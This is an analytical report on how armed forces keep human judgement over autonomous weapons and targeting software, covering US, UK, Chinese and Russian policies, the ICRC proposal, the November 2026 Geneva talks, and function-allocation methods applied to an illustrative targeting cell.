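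Operators must have training, a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Commanders may use a weapon only in keeping with its design, testing and approval, and may not turn an exempt weapon into one that needs review without getting that review. This last duty matters because a weapon's classification depends on its intended use as well as its hardware. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes weapons that could act autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous based only on doctrine and policy.

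The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have defended the word as deliberately flexible, since the right amount of judgement differs between a missile defence battery and a drone over a town. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate, and that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover the requirement to design for human judgement. A waiver therefore removes the independent check on whether a weapon meets that requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the United States loses exclusive control of autonomous weapons once it transfers them abroad.

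It is hard to tell how well the review works. Before the 2023 revision, a Pentagon official confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Since the revision, the department has declined to discuss individual weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The review may have discouraged bad proposals, or developers may have designed weapons to avoid it, and the public record doesn't settle which. A congressional watchdog did examine the Pentagon's wider AI guidelines, and found in October 2026 that weapons and other AI projects do not always follow them closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

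### The 2026 revision

The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

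The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what will change. The update must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Corrective action after the outcome of a strike comes too late. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear, and the only mention of human oversight is in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. Commanders remain accountable, but the clause on their accountability covers free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not the choice of whom to attack.

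A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how a fast rewrite would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths. He argued that if an American weapon kills people in an allied country, the ally may expel American forces from their bases there, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in that country. He also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the current directive mostly leaves out. He wanted answers by 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

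Congress may still write its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the panel's vote does not make them law. The same article reports that in January Hegseth told his department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Because no treaty requires a person to approve each strike, that requirement leaves the human role largely to Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

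Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced the new command on 30 September, and that an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operations. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and in large numbers. If many of those are autonomous and none of the exemptions fits, the senior officials will have many reviews to carry out.

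### Britain, China and Russia

In its 2022 policy statement, the British defence ministry promised "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Under the statement, involvement can be live supervision or operating limits that people set in advance. The ministry's rulebook on AI, JSP 936, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" instead.

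That makes the British standard broader than the American one, because it also covers decision-support software. It is also looser, since the public statement has no equivalent of the two rounds of senior approval. Britain's planned targeting network, with its principle of "human by exception", could arguably meet the standard if people choose the exceptions carefully, but it could also meet it on paper if they choose them badly. In November 2026, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties under these plans, and criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry will struggle to find out whether the level of human involvement it chose was appropriate.

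China's position is less strict than it first appears. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon falls into this category only if it is lethal, runs without human control through its entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, and an off switch alone would exempt it from the ban. China would allow "acceptable" weapons with a high degree of autonomy if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law of war. People would need a working means of intervention but would not have to decide on each target. This would permit some arrangements that Article 36, the British weapons-law group, would call a loss of control.

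Russia accepts that people should control weapons but has argued in the same talks that each state should choose how. It contends that existing law governs autonomous technologies. The legal news service Jurist reports that Russia relied at the November conference on its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

### What the Red Cross would ban

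The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the most influential proposal for new rules. Since 2021 it has recommended prohibiting two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings.

Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. Forces could use them only against objects that are military by nature and only where civilians are absent, and would have to limit the duration, area and scale of their use. People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

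These limits would prevent an autonomous weapon from attacking the enemy headquarters in the earlier village example. The headquarters is a house that officers have taken over, so it is a military objective because of its use, not its nature, and there are civilians next door. A person could still approve a strike on it with the help of software, however poor, because the proposal covers autonomous weapons and not decision support.

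The prohibition on targeting people seems to be the harder of the two to agree on. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, called for governments to "revisit" it. The prohibition also conflicts with American policy, which requires senior review of autonomous weapons aimed at people but does not forbid them.

Russia opposes binding rules on the grounds that existing law is enough. This argument has some force because Article 57 applies to every weapon, but the example of the valley shows what existing law leaves open. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In its June memorandum, it argues that AI can reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise, and that competitors are building the same technology anyway. If the claim about precision is right, a broad ban could lead to more civilian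 deaths. But the claim is empirical, and it supports weapons that have passed realistic tests much more strongly than it supports autonomous weapons in general. The worry about competitors is a reason to want a treaty that also binds them, unless one expects them to cheat.

### Geneva, November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Decisions need consensus, so one government can block them. A group of government experts had spent years on a draft, and its 2024 and 2025 versions called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules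 on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down. Løvold favours a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed.

The convention's review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Early in the week most states backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen supported a deadline of one year. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, slightly overstates support, since Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

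By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what that was. Supporters then conceded one term after another through the night. At about two on Saturday morning the text still provided for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

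The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. States will then decide, again by consensus, whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The conference changed nothing for an armed force buying software or weapons now. The general law of war and the policy of the force's own government still determine which roles humans must fill.

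| Instrument and status | Operator | Commander | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (binding on its parties) | Stop an attack that has clearly become unlawful, if able to | Verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, weigh the expected harm | No direct duty under Article 57; the state must review new weapons |
| US Directive 3000.09 (Pentagon policy, under revision) | Use the weapon with appropriate care, as trained | Keep to the uses that testing and approval cover | Design for "appropriate levels of human judgment", test realistically, obtain any senior approvals |
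| UK policy (no treaty force) | Supervise live where the context calls for it | Set operating limits where live supervision is absent | Build in involvement that suits the context |
| China's 2022 paper (negotiating position) | Be able to suspend the weapon at any time | Comply with the law of war | Avoid weapons that have all five "unacceptable" features |
| ICRC proposal (not law) | Supervise effectively, intervene and switch off in time | Limit targets, area, duration and scale; keep away from civilians | Build no unpredictable or anti-personnel autonomous weapons |
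| November 2026 conference decision (mandate for talks) | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

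## Dividing a decision into tasks and assigning each

The law of war gives duties to the people who plan and decide on attacks, but it does not specify whether an analyst or a program should match a radio signal to a truck, so an armed force has to decide that itself. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for assigning each task in a process to a person, a machine or both. They have argued about how to do it since 1951. The oldest method has drawn criticism for most of that time, but practitioners in the 1990s still used it more than any other.

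### The procedure and an example cell

Whatever method a force prefers, the work has roughly five steps:

1. Describe the work as people do it now, including informal parts such as the phone call to ask where a report came from.
2. Split it into tasks small enough to hand over one at a time.
3. Compare ways of doing each task: a person alone, a machine alone, or one helping the other.
4. Assign the tasks.
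5. Check the whole. The people must be able to do everything they have ended up with, and each must get what they need from the earlier tasks.

Most published methods concern the comparison and the assignment.

A hypothetical targeting cell makes the methods easier to compare. In a 12-hour shift, its software nominates 240 targets, or 20 an hour. Of these, 24 (10%) are invalid, meaning that a full and correct check would reject them, for example because a truck belongs to a television crew or a headquarters moved out the day before. The other 216 are valid. Three human reviewers handle all 240, and nobody in the cell knows which are invalid. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real system's error rate.

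The cell's work splits into seven tasks: scanning the sensor feeds, matching reports of the same object, checking that those reports have separate sources, finding out who else is nearby, proposing a response, weighing the expected harm and approving, and watching until the strike in case someone has to cancel it.

### Who does it better

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on American air traffic control that compared people with machines in 11 statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly with smooth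 and precise force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that each task should go to whichever is better at it.

If the cell had only 1951 machines, this rule would leave people with nearly everything except calculation. Software now stores far more than any analyst could remember and recognises many patterns faster and better than people do. Applying the rule today would give software the scanning, the matching and probably the ranking of responses. Fitts and his co-authors expected something like this and warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build.

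The larger problem for a military user is that the list compares only performance. It leaves out the other purposes of human control, such as having someone who can fairly be held responsible for a strike.

The way a force divides the work can also determine in advance whether a person or a machine seems better suited to a task. The psychologist James Reason noted in 1987 that if engineers can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if they cannot, it falls to the "ill-defined flexibility" of a person. For example, if the cell defines the check for separate sources as comparing two sensor numbers, the check is obviously a job for software. An analyst doing the same check might also notice that two reports with different numbers repeat one informant's rumour, but that part of the work is left out if nobody writes it down in the first step.

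### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels. The table adapts the version in Cummings (2014), *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, and adds what would happen in a targeting cell if the reviewer did nothing.

| Level | The computer's part | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No strike |
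| 2 | Lists all the options | No strike |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | No strike |
| 4 | Suggests one | No strike |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No strike |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Strike goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Strike goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Strike goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Strike goes ahead |
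| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Strike goes ahead |

Legal and political debate concentrates on the step from level 5 to level 6, where the person moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. The steps from level 2 to level 4 receive less attention because the person still decides at each of them, but a commander who sees one option has a much smaller decision to make than one who sees them all. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new American tool with this aim. How much of the decision such a tool leaves to the commander depends partly on how many options it shows.

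A single number also hides where in the process the automation sits. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four stages, each with its own level:

- **Acquiring information**, such as scanning drone video for vehicles.
- **Analysing it**, such as concluding that a signal and some trucks belong to one headquarters.
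- **Deciding**, such as choosing to jam the headquarters and leave it standing.
- **Acting**, such as sending the order to the jammer.

Two cells that require an officer's approval at the end could both count as level 5 on the ten-level scale, even if they divide the earlier work very differently. In one, analysts match the reports and software only formats the order, while in the other, software does everything before the approval.

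To choose a level of automation for each stage, Parasuraman and colleagues would first ask how it affects people's workload, grasp of the situation, alertness to the machine's errors, and skills. They would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. These criteria are sensible, but the model gives a commander no way to weigh them against each other, for example to decide how much loss of skill to accept for a faster strike.

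Stages and levels also clarify the British principle of "automation by default, human by exception", which amounts to running the same stage at two levels and using a rule to choose between them. Suppose the example cell sends its reviewers only the 60 nominations with the lowest confidence scores and passes the other 180 automatically. If the scores were unrelated to validity, the 60 would include about 6 of the 24 invalid nominations, and the other 18 would pass unreviewed. If the scores predicted validity well enough for the 60 to include 18 of the invalid nominations, only 6 would pass unreviewed. In both cases, reviewers would have four times as long for each nomination they see. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how well low confidence predicts error, which the force has to measure before it writes the rule.

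### When software starts to propose actions

Researchers have pooled 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, to get a rough picture of what happens as automation moves through the stages. They ranked the systems within each experiment, counting a later stage or a higher level as more automation, and correlated the ranks with the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose with each increase in automation, and −1 that they fell with each increase.

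| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance in routine conditions but worsened it when something went wrong. The evidence for the routine benefit is much stronger than for the other three results, and individual experiments disagree. Some found no trade-off, and others found that medium levels of automation prepared people best to take over.

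The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. A plausible reason is that someone who receives only an analysis must understand the situation to decide what to do, while someone who receives a proposed action can approve it without that effort. In the example cell, this would be a reason to prefer software that reports "these two signals probably come from one headquarters" over software that recommends "strike this with artillery".

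The argument needs some care because the automation in these experiments stopped completely and people resumed the task by hand. With the cell's 24 invalid nominations, the software keeps running, and a wrong nomination looks much like a right one. Reviewers would have to notice the error before they could correct it. That is harder for anyone prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself.

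In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots flew a simulation in which they always did the tracking and monitoring by hand. Either the pilots did all the targeting, the computer found and identified the target and left them the weapon release, or the computer did all the targeting. Tracking error was higher when pilots did the targeting by hand than in either automated condition, and it also differed between those two. Handing over the targeting evidently left the pilots more attention for their other work. The main reason to leave the release with pilots is so that they can refuse a wrong target, but tracking error does not measure whether they would.

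Applying laboratory numbers to a new system is also risky. Jamieson and Skraaning recall Harold Price's 1985 complaint that allocation methods required large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. Hardly anyone has such data for a targeting cell. The pooled experiments give designers good reason to look for problems at the boundary between analysis and decision, but designers cannot use them to predict how many of the 24 invalid nominations three particular reviewers would catch.

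### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they need and by how uncertain the conditions are. She took three of her four categories from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and added the fourth, expertise.

- **Skill** is practised, nearly automatic control, such as keeping an aircraft level. Machines should usually do this if their sensors are reliable. People struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes and take about half a second to react.
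- **Rules** cover procedures, such as the checklist for an engine warning light. Software follows a tested procedure more consistently than people do, but it may start the wrong one.
- **Knowledge** means forming a plan for a situation that no procedure fits. Cummings would have software gather and filter the data for a person.
- **Expertise** is knowledge that someone has had to use under very different conditions. She leaves this to people, with software helping.

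She illustrates knowledge with the airliner that lost its engines over New York in 2009. The captain decided to land on the Hudson River, while the flight computers maintained the glide.

Cummings divided tasks between people and machines according to what computers could do in 2014, when she considered knowledge-based reasoning beyond them. As evidence, she cited a recent "breakthrough" in which a program that learned without labels recognised cats with 15.8% accuracy. AI has since far exceeded those limits, so a force that copied her assignments today would be reserving tasks for people for reasons that no longer hold.

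Her other question, about uncertainty, has held up much better. In the example cell, recognising a certain model of truck in open desert is close to a skill, and software with a good camera should be able to do it. Recognising the same truck under trees, when the enemy has put out inflatable copies, is a different task even though the job description is the same. The assignment should therefore depend on conditions, and someone has to notice when they change.

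Uncertainty is not always a reason to assign a task to a person, though. Cummings also describes the Air France airliner that crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up. The pilots received false information and lacked the knowledge or experience to cope with it. A force that wants people to take over in unusual conditions has to let them practise for those conditions, and a highly automated cell gives them few chances to do so.

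### The work that remains

All these methods can encourage the idea that a machine takes over one task and leaves the others unchanged, which critics of function allocation call the substitution myth. Suppose the cell's three reviewers used to match signals with pictures themselves. They were slow, but they knew the district and had learned which sensors gave trouble there. Once software does the matching, they only review finished matches. After a year they may be much worse at telling a good match from a bad one, so automating the matching can also affect the quality of the review.

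Lisanne Bainbridge described such effects in 1983 as the "ironies of automation". Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002, advising developers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make automated systems good "team players".

de Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list on several grounds. They point out that the 1951 report anticipated the critics. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when these broke down, and it warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose their skill at flying by hand. They also judge the list as a scientific theory and find it plausible, simple, easy to understand, consistent with what psychologists know, and general enough to cover many kinds of system. It fits what engineers actually do, which is to automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people. The critics'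 theories, they add, are hard to test and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular task.

They are right about that last point, since an officer setting up the cell cannot work out from "Make it a team player" who should check the sources. But their main argument concedes a good deal. They present the theory as a way to explain allocations that people have already made, and expressly not as a guide to engineering decisions. A force setting up a targeting cell needs such a guide. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list".

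### Who depends on whom

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents interdependence analysis, a table that designers fill in to plan teamwork. As in any other allocation method, the designer first breaks the work into tasks. For each task, the designer lists the knowledge, skills, senses and resources it needs, and then the possible teams. Each team has one performer and one or more supporters. The designer tries several arrangements, such as the analyst performing with the software's support, and then the reverse. The designer also gives each team member a colour that shows what that member could contribute.

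| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but less than perfectly reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Has to supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The colours show two kinds of dependence. A dependence is hard when the performer cannot finish without help, and soft when help is optional but would improve the result, such as a colleague's warning to watch the step. Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft dependences often distinguish great teams from good ones. A method that looks only for the best performer tends to miss them, because a capable performer can finish without help.

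The designer then works out what each chosen relationship requires. Members have to see the relevant parts of each other's state (observability), know roughly what the others will do (predictability) and be able to influence them (directability). In the example cell, software that matches reports would be yellow because decoys sometimes fool it. An analyst could make it more reliable, but must be able to see which sensor produced each report, know how the software reacts to a decoy, and make it discard a sensor, none of which an "approve" button provides.

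Each solution can create further dependences. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog to find the way and then needs a means of telling the dog where to go. The designer therefore has to repeat the analysis after each change, which is how the method deals with the substitution myth.

The method was applied in a contest of simulated disaster-response robots among 26 teams from eight countries. The teams had different engineers and software, so the results cannot isolate the design method's contribution. The robots also had no enemy trying to deceive them.

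### The same cell under two methods

The next table assigns the cell's seven tasks twice. One column follows the literal rule of the Fitts list, updated for current software, and the other follows interdependence analysis. The assignments are illustrative, and a different judgement of the software's abilities would change some of them.

| Task | Fitts list, updated | Interdependence analysis | Why they differ |
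|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the sensor feeds | Software | Software; analysts sample what it left unmarked | Software cannot report what it failed to detect |
| Match reports of one object | Software | Software; analysts see the sensors behind a match and can reject it | Software is better on average, but decoys can fool it |
| Check for separate sources | Software | Analyst; software traces each report's origin | Software would be checking its own match |
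| Find out who is nearby | Software | Software counts people; analyst can order a new image | The count is only as good as the last picture |
| Propose a response | Software | Software ranks options; officer can add others | The ranking may omit jamming or waiting |
| Weigh the harm and approve | Officer | Officer, with access to the evidence from each earlier task | They agree on who decides, but not on what that officer needs |
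| Watch until the strike, cancel if necessary | Software | Software watches and raises alerts; officer or software can cancel | Watching needs stamina, while cancelling may need judgement |

The two methods assign the same main performer to six of the seven tasks. They differ mostly in the help that performer gets, which a chart listing one name per task would not show.

The exception is the check for separate sources. Under the Fitts list, the check goes to software, which is probably quicker and more consistent at comparing records. But if the same program made the match from the same data, errors in the match will often pass the check too. Some of the 24 invalid nominations would then reach the officer with two apparent confirmations. A second program with its own data might solve this as well as an analyst would. The check should not share the match's weaknesses, a requirement that comparing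 abilities task by task does not reveal.

Interdependence analysis adds to people's workload by giving them a task in every row, and this becomes apparent in the fifth step of the procedure. Three reviewers with 240 nominations have nine minutes of working time for each nomination, before subtracting breaks. If the support tasks do not fit, the force has to hire more reviewers, accept fewer nominations or deliberately drop some of the support. The comparison is quicker to make and is good enough for a first draft.

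### Patterns for military teams

A force can also start from complete arrangements and see which one its mission allows. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five, which differ in who has control, what they control and when. Three options for each would give 27 combinations, and the paper covers the five that matter most in debates about military systems.

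| Pattern | What the people need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person controls in real time | An accurate picture of the present situation | Small reconnaissance drone |
| Several people control in real time | A picture that is complete across the group | Reaper drone, with a pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and intelligence analyst |
| Someone gives exact instructions beforehand | The ability to foresee the situations that may arise | Harpy munition, which searches for a given type of radar for up to two hours |
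| Someone sets a goal beforehand | Foresight, and an understanding of how the system turns goals into actions | Fictional microdrones that hunt people by their faces |
| People and machines work as a team | Justified trust, built up over time | Two soldiers and two robots searching a house |

The patterns further down the table require more sophisticated technology and make it harder to say who was responsible. Van Diggelen and colleagues would therefore use them only for a compelling reason: a need for speed or radio silence, poor communications, or large numbers of machines. Unpredictable surroundings and high risk are reasons to use real-time control.

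The patterns do not guarantee control. The operator of the microdrones lacks control because they could not know what the drones would do about bystanders or a half-hidden face. Van Diggelen and colleagues judge that the Harpy's user does have control, because the user has to foresee only what happens over two hours and the designers did not intend the weapon for cities. That judgement depends on the user respecting those limits, which would rule out sending a Harpy to a town where an air-defence radar is next to a hospital.

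The fifth pattern was not yet feasible when they wrote, because machines were capable of only basic teamwork. AI agents have since become much better at working with each other and with people. Soldiers would still need experience with a particular system before they had good reason to trust it in a dark house.

### Putting intent in early

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose moving human control to the start of the process. They argue that by the time a strike reaches a person for approval, software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person chooses only from the options that remain. Requiring approval for each earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive. They would instead build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights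 that shape each automated choice.

They describe this with an analogy from signal processing that treats the system's activity as a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies stand for things that seldom change, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens parts of the spectrum. The result, S(f), is what the system actually does.

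The diagnosis is right and agrees with the evidence on automated decisions. In the example cell, a commander who would rather listen to enemy headquarters than destroy them should get that preference into the software before it nominates any as targets. A reviewer at the end could only reject them one by one, and might not know about the commander's preference.

The remedy is much less developed. Annett and Giordano report no trial and do not explain how to measure the frequency of an instruction such as "spare the village". Their notation is also inconsistent, as the caption to their diagram uses S(f) for supervisory constraints. The analogy itself has a problem too, because intent changes slowly but the facts that make a strike unlawful can change within seconds, as when a family arrives at the house. Somebody would have to identify that fast signal in advance so that the weighting could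 give it more weight and thousands of others less.

In van Diggelen and colleagues' "early intent" pattern, the commander controls the software through prior instructions or goals. This works if the commander can foresee the relevant situations and understands how the software will interpret the guidance. Their example is a drone told to photograph a village while avoiding its sacred buildings, which has no instruction to follow if it meets a funeral procession. A fixed radar on an empty coast would easily meet these conditions, but a headquarters in a village probably would not.

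Guiding an automated system during a task can help when people can't foresee everything it will face. Cummings cites an experiment in which one operator directed several robots in a search. When the operator could coach the automation as it worked, the results were up to 50% better than when it ran alone. Mistakes do less harm in a search than in a strike, but the finding suggests that commanders should be able to revise their intent after the shift has started.

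Early guidance does not make a later check unnecessary, and its supporters do not all claim that it does. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, which presents the same model, includes mandatory human-in-the-loop checks. It attributes the danger to weak human engagement rather than to autonomy itself. The two kinds of control complement each other because they suit different facts. Limits on area, duration and type of target can be set early, as fixed constraints that no weight for military advantage can override. The cell's commander could forbid nominations within 200 metres of any known clinic. If a clinic opened yesterday and nobody has added it to the map, the software will still nominate the building next door, and one of the three reviewers will have to discover that the clinic is there.

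## Giving people the means to intervene

To discover the new clinic, a reviewer in the example cell needs a recent picture and enough time to examine it. The reviewer also needs a way to stop the strike. A table of who does what cannot guarantee any of these. For each role, the force has to work out what the person must do and how much time they will have, usually measured in minutes or seconds. This check is different for someone who watches a system live than for someone who sets its limits beforehand and then loses contact with it.

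### The time it takes to stop a strike

Someone who supervises a strike live has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the result becomes irreversible:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available

Suppose a rocket launcher is about to fire at the enemy headquarters in the village, and a family drives up to the house. The figures in the table are invented.

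| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The drone's picture reaches the screen | 5 |
| The analyst notices the family | 20 |
| The analyst works out that they are entering the target building | 15 |
| The analyst gets hold of the officer who can cancel | 30 |
| The officer decides | 20 |
| The order reaches the launcher's crew | 20 |
| **Total** | **110** |

The rocket flies for 90 seconds and nobody can divert it, so the last chance to stop the strike is at launch. If the family arrives less than 110 seconds before launch, or while the rocket is in the air, nobody can save them. For those 200 seconds, the analyst supervises the strike only in name. Letting the analyst cancel without calling the officer would shorten this period by 30 seconds, and using a missile that an operator can steer away in flight would shorten it much more. Faster software for matching signals would not shorten it.

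The Patriot air-defence system shows what can happen when operators have too little time to intervene. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator rejects the computer's decision within about 15 seconds. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, judge this too short to sort out false radar tracks or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Between those two incidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning of a hostile radar and fired at it in self-defence, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. More time alone might not have prevented all three incidents, since the US Army later acknowledged that it had no training standard for Patriot and that its procedures for automatic mode were unclear.

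Noticing a problem is often the slowest step in intervening. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) had 12 people, most of whom had flown aircraft, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for help when the operator had not realised anything was wrong, and 35 seconds when they were queued behind another drone. Working out a solution and sending it took 82 seconds.

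In the most automated version of the experiment, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. To judge whether firing was appropriate, the operator needed to have followed what the drone was doing. The veto is therefore of little use to someone who takes minutes to notice that a drone has drifted towards a threat, even though a warning that the drone is about to fire is easier to notice.

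People notice less when they are overloaded, and also when hardly anything happens. As noted in the previous section, they struggle to concentrate on a monotonous task for more than 20 to 30 minutes. One person therefore can't keep watch over approved targets for a 12-hour shift, even if the job description requires it. The cell's reviewers could take turns watching, but each would have to stop reviewing during their turn.

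### What the screen has to show

The display largely determines how long it takes to understand a problem. Cummings and colleagues use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station as a warning. A valve stuck open and hundreds of alarms and warnings went off, but nothing in the control room indicated that the valve was open or showed how much coolant was in the reactor's core. The operators had too much information but lacked the two facts they needed most, so they concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored what did not fit.

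Deciding how much detail to show reviewers is hard. In preliminary work with military personnel, Cummings and colleagues compared two displays for assigning missiles to missions. Users found that a detailed table created too much work, but that a graphical summary left out details they needed to understand the problem. A reasonable compromise is to show the summary first and keep the evidence one click away, provided that reviewers have time to examine it.

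The display can also affect how much harm an error does. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an air-defence experiment in which imperfect software impaired people's performance more when it recommended an identification than when it only gave information about the target's status. That is one reason to show the evidence before the recommendation.

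For a reviewer in the example cell, the screen should show at least:

- which sensor produced each report, and whether two reports share one;
- how old the latest picture is and what part of the area it misses;
- when someone last updated the map of clinics and other protected sites;
- how long remains before nobody can stop the strike, and what happens if the reviewer does nothing;
- whether an order to cancel has reached the weapon.

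Most products could display the first three using data they already have, but someone has to ask the supplier for these displays. The last two are harder because they depend on the weapon and the radio link as well as the software.

Aborting an attack takes more than a cancel button. The order has to reach the weapon, the weapon has to respond to it, and a diverted missile needs somewhere safe to come down. The person who sees the problem also needs the authority to press the button. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that interfaces which hide uncertainty or limit override functions make intervention "more symbolic than substantive". A force can test its abort process by ordering cancellations at awkward moments in exercises, such as during a shift change or when the link is weak, and counting how many arrive in time.

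### A shift with 240 nominations

The example cell's three reviewers have 2,160 minutes between them per shift, or the nine minutes per nomination mentioned earlier. They cannot spend all of that on reviews, if only because they also have to eat, answer the phone and brief whoever relieves them. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would leave the cell 1,512 minutes, or 6.3 per nomination. The threshold comes from other kinds of supervisory work, so it may not be quite right for reviewing targets, but the cell needs some allowance like it.

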